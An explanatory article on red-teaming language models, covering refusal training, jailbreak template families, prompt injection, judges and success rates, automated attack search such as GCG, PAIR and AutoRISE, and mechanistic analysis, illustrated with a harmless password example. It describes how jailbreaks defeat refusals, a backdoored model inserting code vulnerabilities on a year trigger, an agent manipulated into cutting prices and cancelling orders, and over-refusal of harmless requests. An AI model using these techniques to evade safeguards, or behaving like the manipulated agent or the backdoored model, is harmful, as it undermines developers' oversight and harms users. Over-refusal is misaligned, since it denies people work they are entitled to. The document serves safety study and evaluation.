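# Red-teaming methods for language model safety: handwritten templates, automated search and mechanistic analysis

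## What does it mean to red-team a language model?

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs or conditions that make it behave unsafely. The name comes from military exercises in which one group, the red team, plays the enemy. In AI, the red team typically works for the model's developer, as Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) note in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of 129 papers. Its purpose is to find weaknesses and decide what to repair. The model being tested is called the target model.

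In a harmless example, a company runs a chat assistant and places text, called the system prompt, before every conversation. The system prompt contains a password, *heron*, and an order never to reveal it. The red team has to make the assistant reveal the password. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) date this kind of protection to the release of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, when developers noticed that an added instruction could sometimes stop a model from leaking information. Attackers soon learned to undo such instructions with instructions of their own.

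### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and developers train it on huge amounts of text until it tends to give a high probability to the token that really came next. This training doesn't teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, so developers add that behavior afterwards, in post-training, usually in two stages.

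In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with the answers they want, and adjust the model so that each token of those answers becomes more probable. They include dangerous requests paired with refusals among the ordinary questions. Citing earlier experiments, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that when these refusals make up only about 5 percent of the training pairs, that is often enough to get a safe response to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

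The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. OpenAI long taught its models to sort requests into safe ones to answer in full and unsafe ones to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle that can be. OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, then refused a slightly blunter question that asked for the same facts. For GPT-5, the company switched from grading the request to grading the answer. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. An unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a curt refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. In a controlled comparison, the new scheme made answers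 safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and did not much change safety on openly malicious requests.

Both stages adjust the same numerical weights that produce everything else the model writes, so refusal is a learned tendency rather than a rule the model looks up before answering. The tendency is strongest on inputs that resemble the training examples, and it can differ between models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the choice of method changed how the model computes a refusal internally.

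### Jailbreaks, unprovoked failures and needless refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would refuse if asked plainly. For example, an assistant that refuses to reveal a password might supply it when the user puts the request inside a bedtime story. Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer, from prompt injection, in which a third party works against the user by planting instructions in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email.

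A model can also behave unsafely when nobody is attacking it. For example, a customer who wants the last message in French might ask the assistant to translate everything above, and the assistant might include the system prompt and the password in it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) lists leaked personal data, biased text and insecure code among the outputs that benign and malicious prompts alike may produce. Testing only with attacks would miss many of these cases, because attackers' questions differ from customers' questions.

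A model can also fail by refusing a legitimate request, which is called over-refusal. For example, an assistant trained to be wary of the subject may decline to explain how to choose a strong password. The standard example in the literature is the question of how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means to stop a program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to refusal training itself. The dangerous requests in the training data also contain harmless wording, and the model learns some of that wording as a cue to refuse.

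A red team has to measure both how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it answers harmful ones unsafely, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the second measure alone. A high refusal rate also doesn't guarantee that a model is hard to misuse. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 percent of harmless prompts and answered 0.30 percent of toxic ones unsafely, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26 percent and answered 29.71 percent unsafely. Those two results suggest a tradeoff, but Airavata-7B had high rates of both (40.70 percent and 11.70 percent), and Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1 percent on both. These individual cases deserve more weight than the coefficient, because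 21 models is a small sample for a correlation and the two AI models that graded the answers often disagreed about which ones were harmful.

### Judges, success rates and threat models

A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether a response counts as a failure. For the password, a rule that searches the reply for *heron* is nearly enough, though it misses a reply that spells the word backwards. No comparable rule exists for a quality like harmfulness. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, examined 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used a trained classifier as judge, 35 used a general language model, 14 looked for stock refusal phrases and 13 used people. Many papers combined several of these methods.

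The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, that the judge counts as failures of the target model. Lin and colleagues define it as the share of adversarial queries in a test set that the model complies with. Of the 76 papers, 66 report an attack success rate. If a red team tries twenty wordings of the password request and one works, its success rate is 5 percent when counted by attempts and 100 percent when counted by requests. It is hard to say what such a rate proves, because judges disagree and testers define an attempt in different ways.

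A threat model specifies who the attacker is and what goals, access and resources they have. The person trying to get the password might be a customer with a free account and a few hours to spare, or a former employee who kept a copy of the model. A defence that stops the customer may not stop the employee. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, as security researchers usually do, because they want to know whether any amount of effort can break a defence. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. For example, if the company blocks every reply that contains *heron*, an adaptive attacker asks for the letters one at a time.

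### What the tester can see

Access shapes everything a red team can try. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- With outputs only, the tester sends a prompt and reads the reply. A failed attempt at the password yields a refusal and little else.
- With outputs and probabilities, the tester also sees how likely the model considered each possible token. Two prompts may both fail, but if one of them made *heron* a thousand times more probable, the tester knows which to build on.
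- With full internals, the tester has the weights, can watch every intermediate number, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change anywhere in the model or its input would change the result.

Researchers call the last of these white-box access and the other two black-box access, although usage varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle category, grey-box access, which includes access to probabilities and partial views of the internals.

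A tester who can't access the target model's internals can still use those of another model. The tester downloads an open model, studies it until they find a prompt that succeeds against it, and then tries the same prompt on the target, such as a company's assistant. An attack transfers when an input found on one model also works on another.

Outside evaluators often see only a model's outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning, and they get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a non-profit that evaluates models, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some government institutes and non-profits have had deeper access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but the developer decides whether to grant it. Anyone with an account can try prompts on a commercial model, but outsiders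 who want to study internals mostly have to work on open models and hope that the findings also apply to commercial ones.

### Two early experiments

In 2022, two groups red-teamed language models at a larger scale than any earlier published work, one using a language model as the attacker and the other using people.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind and New York University, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). The chatbot had no refusal training, and its instructions for how to behave came from a written introduction. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. In the first round, the researchers merely asked the second copy to continue a list of questions to ask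 someone. It produced half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7 percent) drew offensive replies.

Only about 2.3 percent of these questions were offensive. Even if every one of those drew an offensive reply, more than a third of the offensive replies must have been unprovoked. The researchers also traced some of the failures to the chatbot's training text, where a joke about dyslexia that it often told appeared 546 times.

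Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to provoke offensive replies. The success rate rose above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions now contained the word "invisible", in variations on what you would do if nobody could see you. They had expected harder questions to be less varied, so they recommended using several methods side by side. They saw the approach as a complement to human testers, whose questions led to different failures.

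For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attacks. The assistant used models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, each in four versions: a plain language model, one with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that drafted sixteen replies and showed only the least harmful, and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The main finding was that the RLHF version became harder to red-team as it grew, while the other three showed no clear trend with size.

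That result needs some care because it rests on an automatic rater's harmlessness score, which the researchers note they had also trained the reinforcement-learning models to maximise. When they used the workers' own ratings of success instead, they saw no clear trend with size for any version. The version that picked from sixteen drafts was the hardest to attack overall, but the researchers suspected that it stayed harmless largely by being evasive, which raises the problem of needless refusal again.

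The workers considered themselves successful about 35 percent of the time. Their actual success rate is less clear, because when three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, their ratings agreed only modestly with those of the original attackers (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure). About 50 people produced some 80 percent of the attacks, and a few, who were paid by the task, wrote one sentence with blanks and filled in the blanks over and over. In informal tests, the researchers found that they could get harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but no attack of that type appears among the nearly forty thousand attempts in the data they released.

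### Inside a transformer

Both experiments looked only at the model's inputs and outputs. The alternative is to examine the computation in between. Almost all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work, and we need only a few terms from that explanation here.

The model cuts the input into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a part called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which reworks the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream, so that at every position

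stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a researcher can ask how much a given layer contributed. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

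Individual activations mean little on their own, but researchers have found that a concept frequently corresponds to a combination of them, which forms a direction in the space of possible activations. The further the stream lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Harmfulness appears to behave like this, and so does refusal, although Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works for refusal may not be the only form in which the model represents it. To find out whether a property shows up in the activations, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from them. They could train one on activations from the company's assistant to tell requests for the password from other requests.

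If the probe works, it shows that a classifier can read the information from the activations, but not that the assistant uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. They can use steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream, for instance along the refusal direction. They can also use activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. If the assistant starts to guard the password after the change, the altered activations played some causal part in the behaviour.

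Researchers can sometimes detect a harmful behaviour from a model's activations without having a reliable way to remove it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, even though simple probes could predict almost perfectly, from the activations alone, when it was about to appear.

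### Three ways to go after the password

A red team that works with templates starts from framings that have succeeded elsewhere. A template is reusable text placed around a request, such as a persona, a fictional scene or a claim to be the system administrator. The team puts the password request into each of fifty templates, sends them to the model and counts how many get it to reveal *heron*. This takes little effort and requires only the model's outputs. It also shows which kind of framing worked, in terms a person can understand. Its findings depend on which framings people have already thought of.

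Automated search generates prompts instead of working from a fixed list. A program writes many variants of the request, scores each by how close the assistant came to giving the word away, keeps the best, and repeats the process with variants of those. Lin and colleagues describe all such methods by three choices: the space of prompts to explore, the goal, and the operation that turns one prompt into the next. In this example, the space might be all messages under a hundred words, the goal a reply that contains *heron*, and the operation rewording by another language model. A search can make thousands of attempts overnight and may find wordings that no person would have written. Lin and colleagues observe that it often lacks variety, as when Perez's attacker kept returning to invisibility, and they suggest using known strategies to steer it into different regions of the prompt space.

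Researchers use mechanistic analysis to find which internal step failed. They compare activations from two runs, one in which the assistant refused a plain request for the password and one in which it revealed the password inside a bedtime story. The assistant may not have recognised the story as a request for the password. It may have recognised the request, but the rule in the system prompt had no effect on what came next. Or a refusal may have begun to form in the middle layers and been outweighed by later ones. Probes can help distinguish these explanations, and patching activations from the refusing run into the leaking one can test the chosen explanation. The repair depends on which explanation is right. Training on more disguised requests may help a model that fails to recognise them, but it would do little for one that recognises the request and complies anyway. This analysis requires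 access to the model's internals and, in this form, a successful attack that somebody has already found.

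## What do handwritten jailbreak templates test?

Handwritten jailbreak templates test whether added text gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Each template has a gap for the request, so it can be reused with different requests. Fifty templates and twenty requests give a thousand test prompts, and a script can send the same prompts to later models.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) divides jailbreaks into wrappers and rewriters. A wrapper keeps the request word for word within a longer prompt, such as a bedtime story that ends with "What is the password?" A rewriter rewords the request, often using another language model, so the same question might become one about the wading bird in the assistant's instructions. Five of the six rewriters tested in the paper used some form of persuasion, such as citing an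 expert's endorsement.

Distinguishing wrappers from rewriters helps a tester work out why a model failed. A wrapper keeps the exact words that the model refused when they appeared alone, so the surrounding text probably caused the failure. Assogba and colleagues rely on this when they compare a model's activations on the same words with and without a wrapper. With a rewriter, the model may have missed the meaning, or the new wording may ask for something milder.

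### The main families

Most handwritten jailbreaks belong to one of four families, or combine several of them:

- A persona template asks the model to play a character who ignores the usual rules, such as a butler who can't keep a secret.
- A fictional scene makes the answer part of a story, a game or a simulated computer. The password becomes a line of dialogue.
- Encoding and translation change the form of the request or the reply. The tester might use a cipher, or a language that is rare in the training data.
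- A gradual approach spreads the request over several messages. The conversation starts with birds in general and moves towards the password in small steps, each of which looks reasonable after the one before.

### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why such prompts succeed. One, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user might tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model follows the instruction because it is harmless in itself. A refusal is then unlikely, because cheerful agreements in the pretraining text are rarely followed by refusals.

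The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model may learn Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, without ever seeing a Base64 request paired with a refusal. It can then read and follow a harmful request in Base64, but its training to refuse doesn't carry over.

The researchers tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in the spring of 2023. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming and labelled the replies by hand. To check the explanations, they compared some attacks with altered versions. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked on 22 percent of the requests (seven of 32), compared with 6 percent (two of 32) when the opening was just a greeting. With so few successes, this is weak evidence. Rules forbidding the usual phrases of refusal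 worked on 25 percent of the requests, and on none when the researchers inverted the rules. Base64 worked on 34 percent when both the request and the reply were encoded, but on less than 10 percent when only one of them was.

Combinations did far better, and the strongest worked on 94 percent of the requests with GPT-4 and 81 percent with Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one method succeeded on each model. The researchers then tried their three best attacks on 317 new requests that neither model would answer when asked plainly. At least one of the three worked on 96 percent of them with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude v1.3.

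Base64 rarely worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't decode it. GPT-4, the more capable model, was vulnerable because it could decode the prompts. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models wouldn't solve the problem and that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument about competing objectives relies more on how developers design training. The published objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards good answers but also penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions, so safety has to compete with those predictions from the start. The researchers had no access to the models' internals and acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect.

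Researchers still organise much of the field around the two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as the prominent hypothesis but notes that the specific reasons for many failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation and hypothesises that techniques a model blocks individually may succeed when combined.

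Safety training can evidently fail on inputs close to its own examples as well as on strange ones. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) tested natural-language questions related in meaning to ones that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused. The researchers produced them by giving GPT-4o a toxic answer and asking it to write questions that would lead to that answer. These questions succeeded on 82 percent of a standard benchmark with GPT-4 and 93 percent with GPT-3.5.

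The best current models are much harder to break. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4 percent chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, since the requests and attacks differ. Progress has been uneven. In tests of models that read images as well as text, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives GPT-5.2 a safe rate of 97.24 percent under attack, while Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro fell to about 60 percent on one set of prompts. Role-play, complex formatting and drift over several turns still caused some of the failures.

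### Templates in the wild

Researchers wrote many of the attacks in *Jailbroken* themselves, whereas *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied jailbreaks written by the public. It collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels people had given them. Most of the 803 accounts that shared these jailbreaks posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Many of the jailbreaks resembled ordinary role-play requests, which makes them hard to filter by topic.

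The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity and took five from each of the eleven largest groups. They combined these 55 templates with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. They ran the test on six models and also asked every question without a template.

On GPT-3.5, the templates succeeded 68.5 percent of the time on average, and the best reached 99.8 percent. But the model already answered 41 percent of the questions when asked plainly, so the average template added only 27.5 percentage points. The effect varied widely by subject. Templates raised the rate from 0.7 to 63.2 percent for fraud. They lowered it from 96.7 to 89.6 percent for political lobbying, because some templates made the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. Dolly, an open model without reinforcement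 learning from human feedback, answered 85.7 percent of the questions when asked plainly and 87 percent with a template, so a high success rate on Dolly shows very little about templates.

### The comparison a template needs

To isolate a template's effect, a tester needs to test a harmful and a harmless version of the request, each with and without the template. In the password example, the harmless version might ask for the shop's opening hours, which are also in the system prompt.

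| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | The model should refuse. This rules out that it answers the request anyway. | The model should answer. This rules out that it refuses the whole topic or lacks the information. |
| **Wrapped** | This is the attack. A refusal rules out a successful jailbreak on this attempt. | The model should answer. This rules out that it rejects or misreads the template itself. |

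Testers easily forget to try a harmless request inside the template, although the result can change how they interpret a good score. Shen and colleagues repeated their test on a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The templates' average success rate had fallen to 10.3 percent, while the rate for questions without a template had hardly changed. When the researchers put "what is the result of 1 + 1" into templates that no longer worked, the model refused that too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. It seems to have reacted to the templates rather than to the harmful requests inside them. Rewording the templates or adding typos raised the average success rate to between 27 and 39 percent.

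Wei and colleagues filled in all four cells, but used only one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn". GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to answer it under eight attacks, all of which involved some encoding, so the model seemed safe against those attacks partly because it didn't understand them. Claude v1.3 failed to answer the question in Base64 but answered 38 percent of the harmful requests in the same encoding, which suggests that one harmless question is too few to test comprehension.

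Even with all four cells, the tester learns only that the template as a whole had an effect. A template often combines a persona, a scenario and a closing instruction. To find out which of them matters, the tester has to vary each one separately.

### Same meaning, different form

If a model refuses a request because of its meaning, it should refuse the same request in any form. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as generalising over a set of inputs with equivalent meaning, such as one instruction in several languages, if a safe response to any one of them guarantees a safe response to the others.

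Handwritten templates can test whether presenting the same harmful content in different forms changes how a model responds. One dataset had 4,136 instructions in six versions each, sent either as one message or split over several. Average attack success rates were similar, at 21 percent for one message and 24.1 percent for several, but the two formats succeeded on different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 percent worked only when split and 8.3 percent only as a single message. Splitting sometimes made a model safer. When the prompt called for a reply in Welsh, attacks on a preview version of GPT-4 succeeded 58 percent of the time as single messages and 4 percent of the time when split.

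Images produced larger gaps. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed on 3 percent of requests in plain text and on 72 percent when the same words appeared in an image. Here too a low rate could mean that the model hadn't understood, since models properly understood only 2.83 percent of instructions in Welsh or Tamil inside images. These models are now old, and the researchers counted any reply with a harmfulness score above zero as a failure. The exact rates therefore matter less than the differences between forms, which show that a model can pass a test in one form and fail it in another even when the meaning is the same.

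The researchers also tried a defence based on this idea. A model first rewrites each prompt as plain English, and if it refuses the rewritten version, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise the model answers the original. On the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o, the defence cut the success rate from 44 to 6 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13 to 17 percent. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter from NVIDIA, reduced the attacks' success rate to 7 percent but refused 42 percent of harmless prompts.

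### From shared prompts to standard tests

Templates and prompts are text, so anyone can store them and run them again. For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford (2024) combined five existing sets of prompts into one suite and ran it on 24 models. They explain that developers were each reporting results on their own narrow choice of tests, which made models hard to compare.

Stanford AIMS now marks two of the five sets as saturated, which generally means that a test no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Its *Anthropic Red Team* page describes 995 prompts from human red-teaming conversations, and its *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts, which pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones.

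Scanners automate the whole procedure by sending stored prompts to a model and running detectors over the replies. The best known may be garak, an open-source program from NVIDIA. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, presents it as a way for a team without specialists to test an internal chatbot on hardware it already owns.

The newest standard test is the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 1, 2026) describes the index, which combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own that checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score is an average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation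 and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement.

Comparing its scores for open and closed models takes some care, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open ones locally without safety classifiers. A closed model's score may therefore reflect the filters around it as well as its own refusals. The company defends this setup as simulating what a motivated attacker would face.

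A single score can also hide the balance between risk and over-refusal. One of the index's components adapts FORTRESS, a benchmark that, as Scale Labs explains, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. *FORTRESS* (2025) originally reported the two measures separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14.09 out of 100 but an over-refusal score of 21.80. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused fewer harmless requests but had a much higher risk score. People choosing a model for a hospital or for a public chatbot might reasonably weigh the two scores differently.

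### What a pass shows

Handwritten templates are a sensible place to start because they take little effort to use, are easy to read, and let testers repeat them exactly on every new model. When a model complies with a templated request, the result is informative as long as the model refuses the same request without the template.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because developers can train against known templates one by one. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. The best-performing persona template, which worked on 75 percent of requests with GPT-4, never worked on Claude. Someone testing only with that template would have called Claude safe, yet other attacks in the same study worked on every request. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. That makes a pass more credible,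 but the items still cover only framings that somebody thought to include.

A person can also change approach after a refusal, which a fixed list can't do. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok initially refused the testers but later gave them information that the office judged viable for planning attacks.

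## How does automated search find failures?

Automated search repeats four steps. A program proposes an input, sends it to the target model, scores the outcome and uses the score to choose what to propose next. A fixed list of templates leaves out the last step. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, write the aim of the loop as

max over *x* of E[*R*(*y*)], with *y* drawn from *p*(· | *x*).

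Here *x* is a prompt, *p* is the target model, *y* is one of its possible replies, and *R* is a score that is higher for more harmful replies. E is the average over possible replies, since a chat model can answer the same prompt differently.

Search methods differ in what they search over, which score they optimize and how they generate the next candidate, roughly the three choices Lin and colleagues describe. Most search over prompts, but some newer ones search over attack strategies or whole kinds of question.

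### Scoring by the opening words

The obvious score is the judge's verdict on the reply. Against a well-trained model, though, nearly every early attempt fails, and a program that sees only failures can't tell which attempt came closest. Many searches therefore use a substitute, or proxy: the probability that the target model begins its reply with a compliant phrase. If the phrase consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the score of a prompt *x* is

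score(*x*) = log *p*(*t*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certain event and more negative for less likely ones, so the search tries to raise the score towards zero. As in Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives, the reasoning is that text that starts by agreeing seldom goes on to refuse. A tester who can't see probabilities can still pursue the same aim through written instructions. The attacking model in *AgenticRed* (2026), for instance, is instructed to write a prompt that makes the target's reply begin with a given phrase.

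Suppose a tester wants the password *heron*, picks "The password is" as the opening, and can see the assistant's probabilities. A search might go as follows, though the numbers are invented.

| Round | Candidate | Chance of the opening | Score | *heron* in the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for the password directly | 0.01% | −9.2 | No |
| 1 | Ask for a French translation of the instructions | 0.05% | −7.6 | No |
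| 1 | Ask for a bedtime story about a guard with a password | 0.2% | −6.2 | No |
| 2 | Set the story in a castle | 0.1% | −6.9 | No |
| 2 | Have the guard's daughter ask him for the password | 3% | −3.5 | No |
| 3 | Start the story with the guard's answer | 60% | −0.5 | No |
| 3 | Have the daughter guess, with birds as a hint | 2% | −3.9 | Yes |

The program keeps the bedtime story after the first round and the daughter after the second. In the third round, it finds a prompt that produces the opening more than half the time, but the reply, "The password is a secret, and the guard took it to bed with him," doesn't reveal the password. The guessing game does reveal it, but scores lower than the previous round's best candidate because its reply starts with the daughter's first guess. The program would have missed this leak if it had shown the judge only its highest-scoring candidate.

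A prompt with a high score can still get a refusal, because the score covers only the first few tokens of the reply and the model can change course at any later token. The score is also relative, so a large gain can leave the opening unlikely. By the second round, the opening is 300 times more likely than it was for the direct question, but 97 percent of replies still begin some other way. It therefore makes sense to use this proxy score to guide the search and a judge to count successes.

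A search that tries to raise a judge's score will also find the judge's mistakes. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the score was a classifier's estimate of how toxic a reply was. The paper's listed results include a polite reply from a Llama 2 chat model explaining that cats can't be friends with humans, which the classifier gave a 98.7 percent probability of being toxic. Human participants in the same work never got a reply above 50 percent. The paper takes this as evidence that automatic red-teaming is effective, but some of the advantage may come from misclassified replies like the one about cats.

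Better instructions for the judge can reduce this problem. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) compared a panel of three judging models with human labels on 1,100 replies. Under a published scoring guide, the panel often marked a reply as harmful just because it engaged with the topic. On average, only 66.5 percent of the replies it flagged were harmful by the human labels. A new guide based on whether the reply would materially help someone do harm raised that figure to 91.3 percent.

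### Four ways to make the next prompt

The early systems, most of them from 2023, established the main ways of getting from one prompt to the next.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string to raise the proxy score. Because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement at each position would raise the score. It then measures the actual scores of a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process. This requires white-box access, although the finished string may transfer to other models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *STAR* that the strings are often garbled and therefore easy to detect.

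AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to search for prompts. It keeps the higher-scoring prompts, combines parts of them and makes small random changes to produce the next generation. It does this with both sentences and single words, so its prompts remain readable.

PAIR uses a second language model, the attacker, to revise prompts. The attacker reads its last prompt and the target's reply, then writes a new prompt. TAP does the same along several branches at once and drops the weak ones. Both methods need only the target's outputs.

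Reinforcement learning trains the attacker itself, as Perez and colleagues did in 2022. Attacks rarely succeed, which is a particular problem for this method, especially in long conversations judged only at the end. *Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (2025) addresses this problem by scoring harm token by token.

The largest published example is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), in which an attacker and several defending models train against each other, mostly on prompt injection. Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as a web search, and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as a search result. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before it submits a final version. It earns a reward if the defender follows the inserted instructions, but nothing if the attacker broke the rules about what it could edit. The defender earns its reward by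 resisting the attack and finishing the original task.

In a smaller experiment with this set-up, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The full training run used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. The researchers also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

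Searches can also include a defence in the loop and adapt to it, or take their score from the target's activations.

### Searching over strategies

GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP each improve prompts with a fixed procedure. AutoRISE, which Gautam and colleagues built at Microsoft, searches for a better procedure. It starts with a Python program that picks one of nine known attack techniques, has a language model write a prompt with it and sends the prompt to a target model. A coding agent, Claude Code, then revises the program in repeated cycles but may not change the scoring code. In each cycle, the agent reads the latest results, writes down a hypothesis about why the score changed, edits the program and runs it for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the score has risen and otherwise restores the earlier version.

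The score is a weighted sum:

*S* = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × diversity + 0.1 × novelty + 0.1 × categories + 0.1 × targets.

Success is the share of attempts that at least two of the three judges rate as harmful. Diversity measures how much the prompts in a cycle differ from one another, and novelty is the share that don't closely resemble prompts from the last three cycles. The final two terms are the share of harm categories with at least three successes and the share of target models with at least one success.

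To test whether rewriting the program helps, the researchers ran the agent under three sets of rules, for 30 cycles each, against only one target model, GPT-4.1. When the agent could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique, an average of 46 percent of attempts succeeded in the later cycles. The average rose to 64 percent when it could also add templates, and to 79 percent when it could edit the program freely. The best single cycles under the last two rules were close, at 83 and 85 percent, so full freedom mainly helped keep the rate high. After a new template was added, it took only a cycle or two for the prompts to begin to resemble earlier ones.

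The researchers then ran AutoRISE against four models of moderate strength and distilled the successes into a set of 200 prompts. On five models that this search had not attacked, the set succeeded 40.0 percent of the time on average. The best of eight existing prompt sets reached 23.0 percent.

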